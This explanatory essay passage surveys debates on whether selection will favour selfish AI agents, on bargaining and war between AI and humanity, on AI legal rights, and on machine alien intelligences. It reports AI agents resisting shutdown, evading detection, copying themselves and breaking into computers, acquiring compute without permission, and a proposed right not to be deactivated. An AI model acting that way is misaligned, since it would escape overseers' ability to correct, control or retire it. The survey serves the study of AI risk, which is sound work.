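The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects natural selection to favor AIs at people's expense. His argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts with competition among companies and among armies. He predicts that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will become cheaper and faster than human workers. A company that checks every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, so companies will gradually remove oversight and give agents control of bank accounts, hiring and eventually strategy. Armies will face the same pressure from their rivals.

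One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has all the first agent's options and more. Hendrycks therefore expects it to perform better on average, and other companies to copy it. His prediction depends on the extra options being profitable. A company whose agent is caught may pay fines and lose customers, which would favor the agent that obeys the law.

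Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often to the detriment of others. This doesn't require selfish intent. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers then mate again sooner. Such killings may account for a quarter of cub deaths, but the lions don't need to understand why they do it. Similarly, an AI agent will last longer if a company can't easily switch it off, perhaps because the company's operations have come to depend on it. An agent that only appears useful may spread as successfully as one that is useful.

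Selection can also produce cooperation, as it has in ants, but Hendrycks thinks AI development lacks the conditions for it. People might at first be useful to AI systems as a source of different judgements. Once the systems were better at everything, adding people to a group of them would improve its judgements no more than adding toddlers would improve a jury's. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably act against human interests, even if some developers build agents that don't. This could happen quickly, because many generations of AI could pass while one human grows up.

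The conclusion covers very different harms, from unemployment to human extinction. Hendrycks says an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly without intent. Companies have an obvious motive to select systems that replace workers, but this isn't selection for systems that kill people. An argument that AI will cause human extinction also requires systems that people can no longer correct and that take something people need to survive.

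### Are AI systems domesticated?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that meeting Lewontin's conditions isn't enough to make evolution produce selfish creatures. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The more that intelligent agents direct a process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

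Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* mainly compares AI with domesticated animals, and its test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders decide which dogs mate and have selected heavily against attacks on people. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most roam freely and choose their own mates.

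AI developers likewise choose which models to copy, and can select for docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a fiercely competitive market needn't favour selfish machines if customers want helpful ones. Drives for self-preservation and dominance come from blind selection, in which the individuals that survive competition reproduce and nobody chooses them for good behaviour. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion conditionally, saying that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

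This reply answers the claim that competition between companies is enough to make machines selfish. It doesn't show that companies will select for the right traits, since a customer may pay more for an agent that wins contracts than for one that follows rules. Selecting for a trait can also have unwanted effects, as it did when breeders produced dogs that can't breathe properly.

### Breeders and ecosystems

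Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, joined the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. In its breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In its ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and favours variants that are good at spreading.

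Breeding is already common in AI research. Programmers have used evolutionary methods since the 1960s, and researchers now use them to improve language models, the instructions given to them and the rules by which they learn. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to produce an altered version and tests it.

Researchers have studied digital ecosystems only in confinement. About thirty years ago, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, recounts how parasites evolved that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared,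 and cheats invaded them. Ray hadn't programmed any of these strategies. Tierra shows that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour in software, but its programs were tiny and had nothing outside their own world to exploit.

Müller and colleagues find the comparison with domestic animals less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. Farmers breed cows for milk and maize for larger ears, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because they have more of it. Each successful round of selection could therefore make the next generation of AI systems harder to control.

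Attempts to suppress evolving systems may also backfire. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose developers retrain every rule-breaker they detect in the invented population above, but one system in 10,000 breaks rules in a way they can't detect. If it and its descendants leave 10 per cent more copies than the others in each round, they will make up half of the population after about 97 rounds.

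Machines could harm people without being highly intelligent or hostile. The rabies virus has no mind, but it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, made much of the planet uninhabitable for organisms that oxygen poisoned. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, said in its announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive.

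"Sooner or later" is the weak part of that claim. Software needs electricity and computers, and people could live without most of the computers that now exist. The systems would endanger life if they could expand their own supply by taking land, fuel or power stations, which requires far more than copying files. The Brighter Side of News reports that the paper concedes that people still provide the upkeep AI systems need, that open-ended experiments remain in confined test environments, and that breeder scenarios are less likely than ecosystems to end in catastrophe.

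### Boudry's answer

Boudry responded in May 2026 with an essay in the magazine Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. The fuller version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still a breeding programme. Its programs reproduce if they do well on coding tests that people chose.

Müller and colleagues objected that nobody controls the breeding of AI systems centrally, because anyone can modify an open-weight model. Boudry replies that nobody controlled the breeding of dogs or medieval crops centrally either. Thousands of people made their own choices and produced many different breeds instead of one selfish type. Some people will breed AI systems for fraud or cyberattacks, but he attributes the resulting harm to those people's intentions, not to blind evolution. This distinction is sensible as an account of what causes the harm, but it is less reassuring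 about how much harm there could be, since people who wanted a dangerous system could breed one deliberately.

Boudry also denies that intelligence brings a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so getting better at chess gives it no new means of escape. The skills an agent needs to write software and use the internet may be the same ones it would need to copy itself to another computer. Boudry's point about motives still holds, because a system able to escape may have no tendency to do so. Müller and colleagues worry mainly about ability, which matters if a mistake, a criminal or a badly chosen goal supplies the motive.

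Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them, and that people would find them very hard to eradicate. He doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without a catastrophe, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt the feral ones.

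Parasites usually spare their host species because they need living hosts. Feral AI would have the same reason to spare people as long as people ran the power stations and made the chips. Butler described this dependence, which would end if machines could maintain themselves. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans are an exception to his pattern, because they helped exterminate many large animals. He replies that those animals were much less intelligent than their hunters, while feral AI would face domesticated AI. His conclusion therefore depends on the domesticated systems staying capable and loyal.

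The debate continued in July 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the original paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders will have to judge complicated systems by their behaviour, without understanding what produces it, and so may miss rare failures. The arithmetic supports them. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and 10 million uses would then produce about ten disasters.

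In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that nobody will fully understand AI systems, but notes that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. But a dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it, while millions of people may use copies of one AI model on the same day.

They also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and say that when the possibilities include the collapse of society, policy should address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm. He argues that when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, they caused more clots than they prevented, because the disease caused more clots than the vaccine. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the most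 relevant policy. They disagree mostly about how near the danger is and how bad it would be.

### What would turn breeding into an ecosystem?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the distinction into something that inspectors could check. They would ask whether a system, together with the tools around it, has five properties:

1. It can start new copies of itself.
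2. Its memories, instructions, tools or weights persist and pass to later versions.
3. It can vary, for example by rewriting its own code or merging with other models.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid removal.
5. It can act on its surroundings through a web browser, rented computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

Many agents already have most of these properties to some degree. They remain in the breeder scenario because people pay for the computers and decide which copies run. They would leave it once they could obtain computing power without permission, copy themselves onto it and pass on differences that affected how well the copies survived. To keep running, they would also need money or stolen access, and they would have to escape removal for many generations.

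*Reply to Boudry* cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues grant that this isn't evolution, but say it makes a transition to evolution possible. A single escape isn't enough, because selection requires copies that vary and that survive long enough to copy themselves. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, sets a stricter test. It recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans, and replies that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate with no human help at all while continually getting better at it.

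Rana and Singh propose interrupting the process early by preventing agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves unsupervised, and by having developers keep records of each system's ancestry. Müller and colleagues go further and want human control of AI reproduction to be central and complete. Their argument about antibiotics explains why, since partial control could favour the systems best at evading it. But nobody can impose complete control on models whose weights are already public.

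### Losing what people value without a war

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described how competition might destroy what people value even if nobody attacked anyone. He imagined a future in which minds run on computers and can copy or modify themselves. The minds that earn the most can afford to make the most copies of themselves, so traits that don't increase earnings become rare.

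In one of his scenarios, minds replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules that they buy or share. A mind might first replace its ability to calculate, then its ability to plan, and continue until no conscious being remained. The resulting society could be richer and more complex than any in history, but it would contain nobody whose life could go well or badly.

In another scenario, conscious workers survive but have no leisure. People enjoy music, jokes and parties, which may have helped their ancestors reproduce by showing off their talents. If minds could prove their abilities with less effort, perhaps by letting others inspect them, those that spent time on such pleasures would lose out to those that only worked.

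Both scenarios count as existential risks, but they are conditional. Minds that enjoy themselves might stay competitive if enjoyment helped them work, and those that already had enough wealth could live on it without competing. Over a very long time, though, owners who spent their income on pleasure would own a shrinking share of total wealth as others reinvested theirs. Bostrom argued that in some circumstances only global coordination could prevent the loss, by changing which kinds of life have an advantage. He used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could do this.

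*Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, cautions against assuming that AI systems will behave like evolved organisms, because engineers rather than natural selection made them. That weakens predictions of machine ambition but leaves Bostrom's argument largely intact, because competition can spread an efficient way of working even if none of the systems has a drive to spread.

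The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose that humans and AI might come to function as one evolutionary individual, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. They present the idea as speculative, but something similar happened when two kinds of microbe fused into the complex cells from which all animals and plants descend. That precedent shows that natural selection can join two lineages as well as set one against the other.

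### Must rivals fight?

Even if evolution or bad design produced machines that wanted what people want, the two sides wouldn't necessarily go to war. In bargaining theory, rivals have a reason to avoid war because it destroys things they could have divided. The political scientist James Fearon therefore asked, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), why rational states ever fight.

Suppose people and a group of machines dispute a resource that is worth 1 to each side. If they fight, the machines have a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and the war does 0.1 of damage to each side. The machines can expect 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, from fighting, and people can expect 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3. Any split that gives the machines more than 0.5 but less than 0.7 is therefore better for both sides than war. The range is 0.2 wide, which equals the total damage from the war.

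The two sides don't have to like each other or share any values. A machine that wanted to turn everything into computing hardware would still prefer a guaranteed 60 per cent of the resource to a damaging war with a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it. Peace in this model needn't be fair. If the machines had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and their losses from fighting were equivalent to only 1 per cent of the resource, they could expect 98 per cent from war, so people could hope to keep at most 2 per cent. Whether humanity could survive on that would depend on the resource.

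Wars can still happen because each side has private information about its own strength. Suppose people don't know whether the machines' chance of winning is 0.6, in which case they would accept a share of 0.5, or 0.8, in which case they would insist on 0.7. If people offer 0.7, they avoid war and keep 0.3. If they offer 0.5, weak machines accept and people keep 0.5, but strong machines fight and people expect only 0.1. The lower offer is better on average if people think the machines are less than 50 per cent likely to be strong. Sensible people could therefore accept a risk of war of nearly 50 per cent.

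People couldn't reliably learn how strong the machines were by asking them, because weak machines would also claim to be strong. Strong machines might be unable to prove their strength without losing their advantage. If that advantage came from a flaw in a security system, demonstrating the flaw would let people repair it.

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides have complete information. Suppose the resource yields 1 unit per decade for four decades. People have a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance after the first decade, because the machines are improving. In a war at either time, each side loses 0.1 units and the winner gets everything the resource yields from then on. If people fight now, they can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 = 2.3 units. If they wait, the machines could expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.3 of the remaining three units by fighting, which leaves people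 with at most 0.7. Even if the machines gave up the whole first unit, people would get at most 1.7, less than they can expect from fighting now.

An agreement that gave people 2.4 units and the machines 1.6 would be better for both sides than a war now, from which the machines can expect only 1.5. But once the machines were strong, they would have no reason to keep the agreement, so people attack while they can. This is the fear behind Liu's technological explosion, and it persists even when the rivals are close together.

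### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have broadly human abilities, can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's and are powerful enough to fight. He argues that both causes of war would be unusually strong between such systems and humanity.

Information would be poor because people have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and can't easily interpret how they work. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. States have centuries of experience estimating what an army can do from its soldiers and weapons, but a change in software might make an AI system much more capable without any visible sign.

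People and AI systems would find it difficult to commit to a bargain because AI abilities could grow suddenly. They might also lack focal points, which are obvious places to settle without negotiating every detail. Countries can agree to stop at a river or an existing border, but AI systems would run on computers spread throughout human society, with no equivalent line between the two sides.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how much they improve, designing AI systems to be more like people, and giving the systems a place in democratic politics. The first two proposals follow from the model, since better measurement narrows the disagreement about strength and slower improvement makes waiting less dangerous. Political participation is harder to justify because a system that could copy itself could also multiply its votes, unless the law gave one vote to each group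 of copies or to each owner.

Machines might not be parties to a bargain at all. Boudry argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while a program's goals are narrow and depend on the task. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes current systems as many specialized models brought together for short jobs, with no persistent entity behind them. If that remains true, people would have no opponent to fight. Recent agents can work alone on longer tasks than chatbots could, which makes Drexler's description less certain, but an agent can finish a long task without caring what happens to itself afterwards.

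### Would legal rights keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They argue that these rights would make people safer, whether or not the systems are conscious.

They argue that current law gives people and misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, reasons to attack each other. People can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, and the system can't own anything or enforce a promise. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace.

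Suppose mutual peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. Attacking a peaceful rival is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. In a single round, both attack. If they meet repeatedly and any attack ends cooperation for good, an attacker gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round. Peace is then the better choice whenever the chance of another round is at least one third. Contracts would create such a series of rounds. Each trade could be small, so neither side would have to trust the other with much at first, and the expected profit from later trades would give both a reason to keep their promises.

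Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be switched off would work less well on its own. It would restrain people without benefiting them, so AI systems would have little reason to trust people to respect it.

But an attack might leave no later rounds, because a victim that no longer exists can't retaliate. The attacker would then lose only the value of trade, which might not be large. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or make 100 inspections, while a person can write one report or make two inspections. To make one inspection, the machine gives up a whole report and the person gives up only half of one. Both gain if the machine gives the person more than half a report but less than a whole one for each inspection. But the machine might gain more by taking the land and electricity that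 keep the person alive and using them to run another machine. Horses could still pull carts after engines replaced them, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Property rights could also worsen the commitment problem. AI systems that could earn and invest might grow richer and more powerful much faster than people, which would give frightened people a stronger reason to act early. Hendrycks lists rights among the dangers. He expects that some systems will take on human traits to appeal to people's compassion, and that governments may respond by granting them a right not to be deactivated. Boudry's comparison with domestication depends on people being able to correct and retire models, and such a right would remove that power. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore most attractive if people are going to lose that power anyway, since otherwise it risks giving up control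 they could have kept.

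## Would an alien intelligence be a machine, and would that make it more dangerous?

If people may one day hand control of their civilization to machines, older civilizations elsewhere may have done so already. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) argues that most intelligence in the universe is probably post-biological, meaning that it began as biological life but has since become artificial. The astronomers Seth Shostak and Martin Rees have defended similar views, as has the philosopher Susan Schneider, who according to NASA thinks that advanced life may run on microchips instead of brains.

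### From radio to machines

Dick notes that stars like the Sun existed about 12.5 billion years ago and that intelligence took roughly 5 billion years to appear on Earth. If it took as long elsewhere, the first intelligent beings could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our galaxy 4 to 5 billion years ago. He assumes that technological civilizations can last much longer than the century or so that humanity has had radio. He also argues that culture changes much faster than bodies do. Under what he calls the Intelligence Principle, a society that can increase its intelligence will do so, or will lose out to others that do.

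On Earth, electronic computers followed radio within decades. Dick thinks a civilization that lasts more than 1,000 years after reaching this stage will almost certainly have become post-biological. If it lasts a billion years, it is biological for only a millionth of that time, so he estimates that one civilization in a million is biological. But this ratio depends on how long civilizations last. If they typically survived for 2,000 years, about half of those existing at any moment would still be biological.

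Humans have had technology for so short a time that almost any technological civilization they met would be older than theirs. According to the review *SETI in 2020* (2021), the astronomer David Kipping and his colleagues showed that this holds even if most technological species are short-lived. Suppose that 99 civilizations in 100 last 200 years and the other lasts a million years. The long-lived ones would still make up about 98 per cent of those existing at any moment, because the others disappear so quickly.

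Machines are also better suited to interstellar travel. They can tolerate vacuum, radiation, extreme temperatures and violent acceleration, and can pass all their knowledge to their successors. A voyage of 10,000 years would take about 400 human generations, but a single machine that could repair itself might complete it. A biological civilization would have good reason to send machines, so the first alien thing humans met could be a machine even if its builders were alive and in charge.

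### How much rests on one example?

The argument about travel relies mostly on physics, and the one about age needs only a few long-lived civilizations. The other arguments generalize from Earth. Nobody knows whether intelligence usually takes 5 billion years to evolve, whether computers usually follow radio, or whether other societies share the human desire for knowledge. Dick acknowledges that Earth is the only data point for how long a technological civilization lasts. *Expanding World Views* (2021), an essay on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, links biological minds to the rise of intelligent machines only "if our own example is typical".

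Even Earth is an incomplete example, because it has produced a civilization with both radio and computers, but machines have not yet replaced that civilization. Dick considers whether moral objections will hold the technology back, and replies that they may lose their force over the long term as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. That reply assumes the principle is stronger than a society's ability to restrain itself, which is the point in dispute.

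In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, the engineer Alex De Visscher (2020) tried to reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on precise values for these quantities. He used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets that develop life, and by how long civilizations last. He drew each value at random from a wide range, 100,000 times, for both biological and machine intelligences. In his main case, machines were the dominant detectable intelligence in the Milky Way in 48.2 per cent of runs and biological beings in 15.7 per cent, while the remaining runs had neither.

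Much of that gap arises because De Visscher counted the galaxy as machine-dominated whenever a run produced both kinds, on the assumption that machines spread faster. In a second case he gave both kinds the same range of lifetimes, and biological intelligences were about 100 times as numerous as machines. Machines still "dominated" 48 per cent of runs and biological intelligences 29 per cent, although biological intelligences were present in more than half of all runs. The simulation shows that machine aliens are compatible with a wide range of assumptions, but it does not show that they outnumber biological ones.

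### Naudé's thought experiment

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) argues that aliens would be machines and concludes that they would threaten human survival. He forecasts that today's AI will grow in scale until it can improve itself, and will then become superintelligent. He expects it to take charge of the world within about forty years of that and to spread through the galaxy, perhaps after millions of years. He expects the same to happen elsewhere because he assumes, following the Copernican principle, that there is nothing special about Earth's position. Some civilizations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

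The Copernican principle is a reason to think that what has happened on Earth is fairly typical. Naudé applies it to events that haven't happened, so his conclusion about aliens can be no more certain than his forecast about people. He also treats other civilizations as nearly inevitable because there are so many planets. But the number of planets is weak evidence for this unless we know the chance that life arises on each, and De Visscher notes that estimates of that chance span 200 orders of magnitude.

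Naudé then presents the dark forest argument as a game, adapted from an article by Shehab Yasser. Earth decides whether to broadcast its presence. If it does, aliens around a nearby star can stay silent, reply or strike.

| Outcome | Earth's result | The aliens' result |
|---|---|---|
| Earth stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Earth broadcasts and the aliens stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Earth broadcasts and the aliens reply | 0 | 0 |
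| Earth broadcasts and the aliens strike | a loss | a gain |

The aliens gain from striking because it averts a possible future attack from Earth. None of their other options gains them anything, so they strike, and Earth does best to stay silent. In a second game, the aliens already know about Earth and move first. If they hold back, Earth can destroy them for the same kind of gain. Earth would do so, so the aliens destroy Earth first.

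These results follow from the payoffs. Contact is worth nothing to either side, and the attacker always gains from a strike and loses nothing by it. The second game is also inconsistent with Naudé's explanation of the gain, because the aliens receive it even if Earth would never have attacked and they had nothing to avert.

With more realistic payoffs, whether the aliens should strike would depend on the numbers. Suppose they value their survival at 1,000 and friendly contact at 5, and lose 5 by striking. If *p* is the chance that Earth would otherwise destroy them, a strike gains them 1,000*p* on average and loses them 10, including the lost contact, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1 per cent. A defender of the dark forest can reply that survival is worth vastly more than contact, which would bring the threshold close to zero. But if a strike also had a 2 per cent chance of leading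 a third party to destroy the attacker, *p* would have to exceed 3 per cent in this example. Naudé writes that an attacker would worry about revealing its location, but his payoffs leave this out.

Neither game refers to machines. The same payoffs would make biological aliens strike, so the games can't show that machines are more hostile. In Naudé's account, a superintelligence stands out for its power to hide and to destroy from a distance. It might, for example, broadcast a computer program that takes over the machines of any civilization that runs it, or instructions for a device that turns out to be a bomb.

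### The pressure to expand

Naudé calls his second argument the Galactic Colonization Imperative. It combines the premises about scarce resources and natural selection with Bostrom's view that delaying space settlement wastes possible lives. Even a peaceful civilization might settle its neighbourhood to keep a dangerous rival from doing so first. Naudé concludes that an alien superintelligence may have a strong incentive to colonize Earth before humans spread into space.

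This argument doesn't fit well with the first one. A civilization that fears discovery shouldn't occupy hundreds of visible planets, and one that expands openly apparently thinks it has little to fear. Both kinds could exist, but evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

Naudé recommends building AI faster, maintaining economic growth until humanity can expand into the galaxy, and doing more research on the Fermi paradox. He also thinks it may be wise to keep radio silence and avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, though that would be hard to do while expanding into the galaxy.

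### Would faster AI development help?

Naudé argues that people may need advanced AI to detect aliens and defend themselves. He writes that an alien AI may eventually kill them if they don't have it, and that having it would give them at least a small chance of survival. This is at most a reason to build advanced AI eventually, and it doesn't show that building it sooner is safer.

Judging by his own figures, there is probably plenty of time. He cites Hanson's estimate that humanity should meet an expansionist civilization in around 500 million years. If that is the average wait and the meeting is equally likely in any year, the chance of it happening in the next century is about one in 5 million. Suppose people delayed advanced AI by a century to make it safer, and that the AI would have protected them perfectly from the aliens. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance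 of AI destroying humanity by more than one in 5 million. If it lowered that chance by one in a thousand, the reduction in risk from AI would be 5,000 times the added risk from aliens.

Hanson's estimate covers civilizations that expand visibly. A hidden one might be much closer, and the dark forest argument does not establish when it would attack. Someone who put the risk of such an attack at one in 10,000 per century would need a correspondingly larger reduction in AI risk to justify delaying AI. But if the aliens are millions of years ahead, gaining a century on them would hardly change the balance of power. The case for haste is strongest against a rival at a similar stage of development, which the age argument makes the least likely kind.

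AI could also be the reason we have found no alien civilizations. Garrett (2024) proposes that artificial superintelligence acts as a "Great Filter", an obstacle that almost no civilization gets past. In his account, it destroys civilizations before they can live stably on several planets, and they typically last less than 200 years. He finds this consistent with the failure of searches so far, though many other explanations are too. If he is right, building AI faster would bring forward the disaster that ended the others. Such short lifespans would also undermine the post-biological argument, which requires machines to outlast their makers. Naudé mentions the same possibility as a reason to take the risk from AI seriously, but still recommends building it quickly.

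### Goals that serve almost any purpose

A machine's ultimate goals may be impossible to guess, but some intermediate goals, called instrumental goals, would help it achieve nearly any of them. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips can make more of them if nobody switches it off and it controls more metal and energy. The same would be true if its goal were to prove theorems or preserve forests. Self-preservation and acquiring resources are therefore useful to agents with very different purposes, and neither requires fear or greed.

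The reasoning applies most strongly to goals that can never be completed. A machine that needs only 100 paper clips gains little from conquering a planet, and the effort might endanger the clips. Instrumental goals also conflict, since seizing resources can provoke an attack.

William Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, applies this reasoning to aliens, whether biological or artificial. Self-preservation would lead them to look for civilizations that might become dangerous. They would want information rather than minerals, because hauling minerals between stars would take more effort than obtaining them at home. Earth's organisms, inventions and music could be new to them, and sending a description of any of these in a message would take little effort.

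Under his dual-goals hypothesis, Lane expects aliens to send hidden probes and watch a young civilization for as long as they can learn from it safely. He expects them to destroy it once it has advanced so far that the danger outweighs the value of further study. A very long-lived civilization might worry about a threat a million years away as much as people worry about one a century away.

Lane thinks rapid progress in AI would do the most to make humanity look dangerous. If he is right, following Naudé's advice could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Naudé also expects competition for resources to drive colonization, while Lane thinks colonies would take too many resources, reveal each other's locations and eventually become rivals. Both start from the same instrumental goals but make opposite predictions, because the behaviour those goals lead to depends on further assumptions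 about how many resources expansion takes and how dangerous it is.

Lane also assumes that aliens' ultimate goals are unlikely to concern less advanced civilizations, so he leaves those goals out. This excludes any civilization that thinks killing its neighbours is wrong. His hypothesis, like Brin's deadly probes, fits the silence no better than an empty galaxy does. It also implies that aliens are probably near Earth and hiding. He proposes checking whether the best-attested reports of unidentified objects match the behaviour he predicts, such as an interest in advanced weapons. A match would be weak evidence, however, because sightings near military sites are more likely to involve radar and trained observers, whatever their cause.

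### Would machines see people as rivals?

Naudé acknowledges that both of his arguments may project evolved human psychology onto machines, which is also Boudry's objection to fears about AI on Earth. Naudé credits Gale, Wandel and Hill with the idea that artificial superintelligences may not see each other as threats or as resources to consume, and might collaborate or keep apart. But their 2019 paper, *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology*, does not make this argument. De Visscher comes closer, suggesting that an AI would probably regard an unrelated biological intelligence as neither a threat nor a resource.

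Gale and colleagues discuss where alien machines would live. If alien computers resemble those on Earth, they may prefer cold, dry places where nothing corrodes and some materials conduct electricity without resistance. They might therefore live in space and have little use for a warm planet with oceans. Gale and colleagues add that such machines may communicate by quantum entanglement, a link between distant particles, and so escape notice. But entanglement can't carry a message by itself, so the machines would still need an ordinary signal such as light.

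Machines that preferred cold, empty space would compete less for planets like Earth. That preference would protect Earth less if they wanted its metal or the Sun's energy, and not at all if they feared what humans might build. A lack of inherited aggression is also only partly reassuring, because a machine could still attack if it calculated that it should. But it might also lack the hatred or pride that keeps a war going after it has stopped being useful.

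Machines might also hold one policy for much longer than biological societies do. If they could copy their goals exactly, a decision to leave others alone or to exterminate them could last for millions of years. Becoming a machine would therefore make a hostile civilization more dangerous without making hostility more likely.

### Could advanced civilizations share norms?

Bostrom suggested in 2024 that humanity may not be free to treat the universe as unclaimed. He used the term "cosmic host" for whatever entity or group has preferences that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations in a very large universe, the builders of a simulation in which humans live, or the powerful beings that religions describe. If its members share norms, humans and any superintelligence they build might have moral or prudential reasons to respect them.

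Repeated dealings could support such norms, as in Salib and Goldstein's model of trade. Civilizations that never meet might still arrive at similar rules by predicting each other's reasoning. If two of them think much alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice about whether to attack. Both would then have a reason to choose peace, because both do better if neither attacks than if both do. This reasoning would work better if advanced civilizations all became similar kinds of machine, so the post-biological argument could support a more peaceful prediction than Naudé's.

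Nobody knows whether minds from different planets would reason alike, and if they were only slightly alike, they would have little reason to cooperate. A much stronger civilization might also impose rules that benefit only itself. Bostrom allows that the members of the "cosmic host", his term for the powers whose preferences dominate the cosmos, could be in conflict or uncoordinated. Even if they shared norms, those norms might not protect humans. They might forbid unprovoked attacks but permit the destruction of any young civilization that builds dangerous machines.

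### Minds that humans could not understand

These arguments all assume that alien behaviour is at least partly intelligible. In *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, Rakić and Katić (2025) consider minds that people might be unable to perceive or understand, even if those minds were nearby. The paper compares humanity to a worm, which human actions can harm even though it has no idea what a human is.

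Rakić and Katić sort alien beings by whether they are more or less advanced than humans in intelligence and in morality. Beings more intelligent than humans but morally inferior would be the most dangerous. Beings superior in both, which Rakić and Katić call the most likely case, could bring benefits or harm. Less intelligent beings would pose little danger because they probably couldn't make contact.

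The last claim is doubtful, since bacteria and viruses kill people without any intelligence. The moral categories are also hard to apply to minds that are supposed to be incomprehensible. Rakić and Katić suggest that morally superior beings would probably include humans among those whose rights count, but they also imagine such beings sacrificing humanity and say humans might have a duty to accept this. If moral superiority is compatible with both outcomes, it doesn't help predict whether humans would survive.

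They also argue that in a nearly infinite universe, intelligence superior to humanity's almost certainly exists. It could still be too far away ever to affect Earth. The little that people can infer about incomprehensible minds comes from physics instead of psychology. If such minds act on the physical world, people might detect the effects without understanding the cause. Humanity's survival so far rules out beings that would already have destroyed it, but not ones that have yet to arrive or take an interest.

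Rakić and Katić recommend more research in astronomy and astrobiology, along with efforts to improve human intelligence and morality. They accept that some entities would probably remain unobservable and incomprehensible however far people advanced.

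## What an attack across interstellar distances would take

An alien mind that people couldn't understand would still have to obey the laws of physics. To harm anyone on Earth, it would have to notice the planet and then send something across interstellar space. Writers have proposed very fast projectiles, invasion fleets, self-copying machines, and harmful messages.

### How far away could others notice Earth?

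*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away humanity's telescopes, including some planned or under construction, could detect humanity's own technology. This avoids guessing what equipment aliens might have.

| Sign of technology | Greatest distance (light years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network | 65 |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
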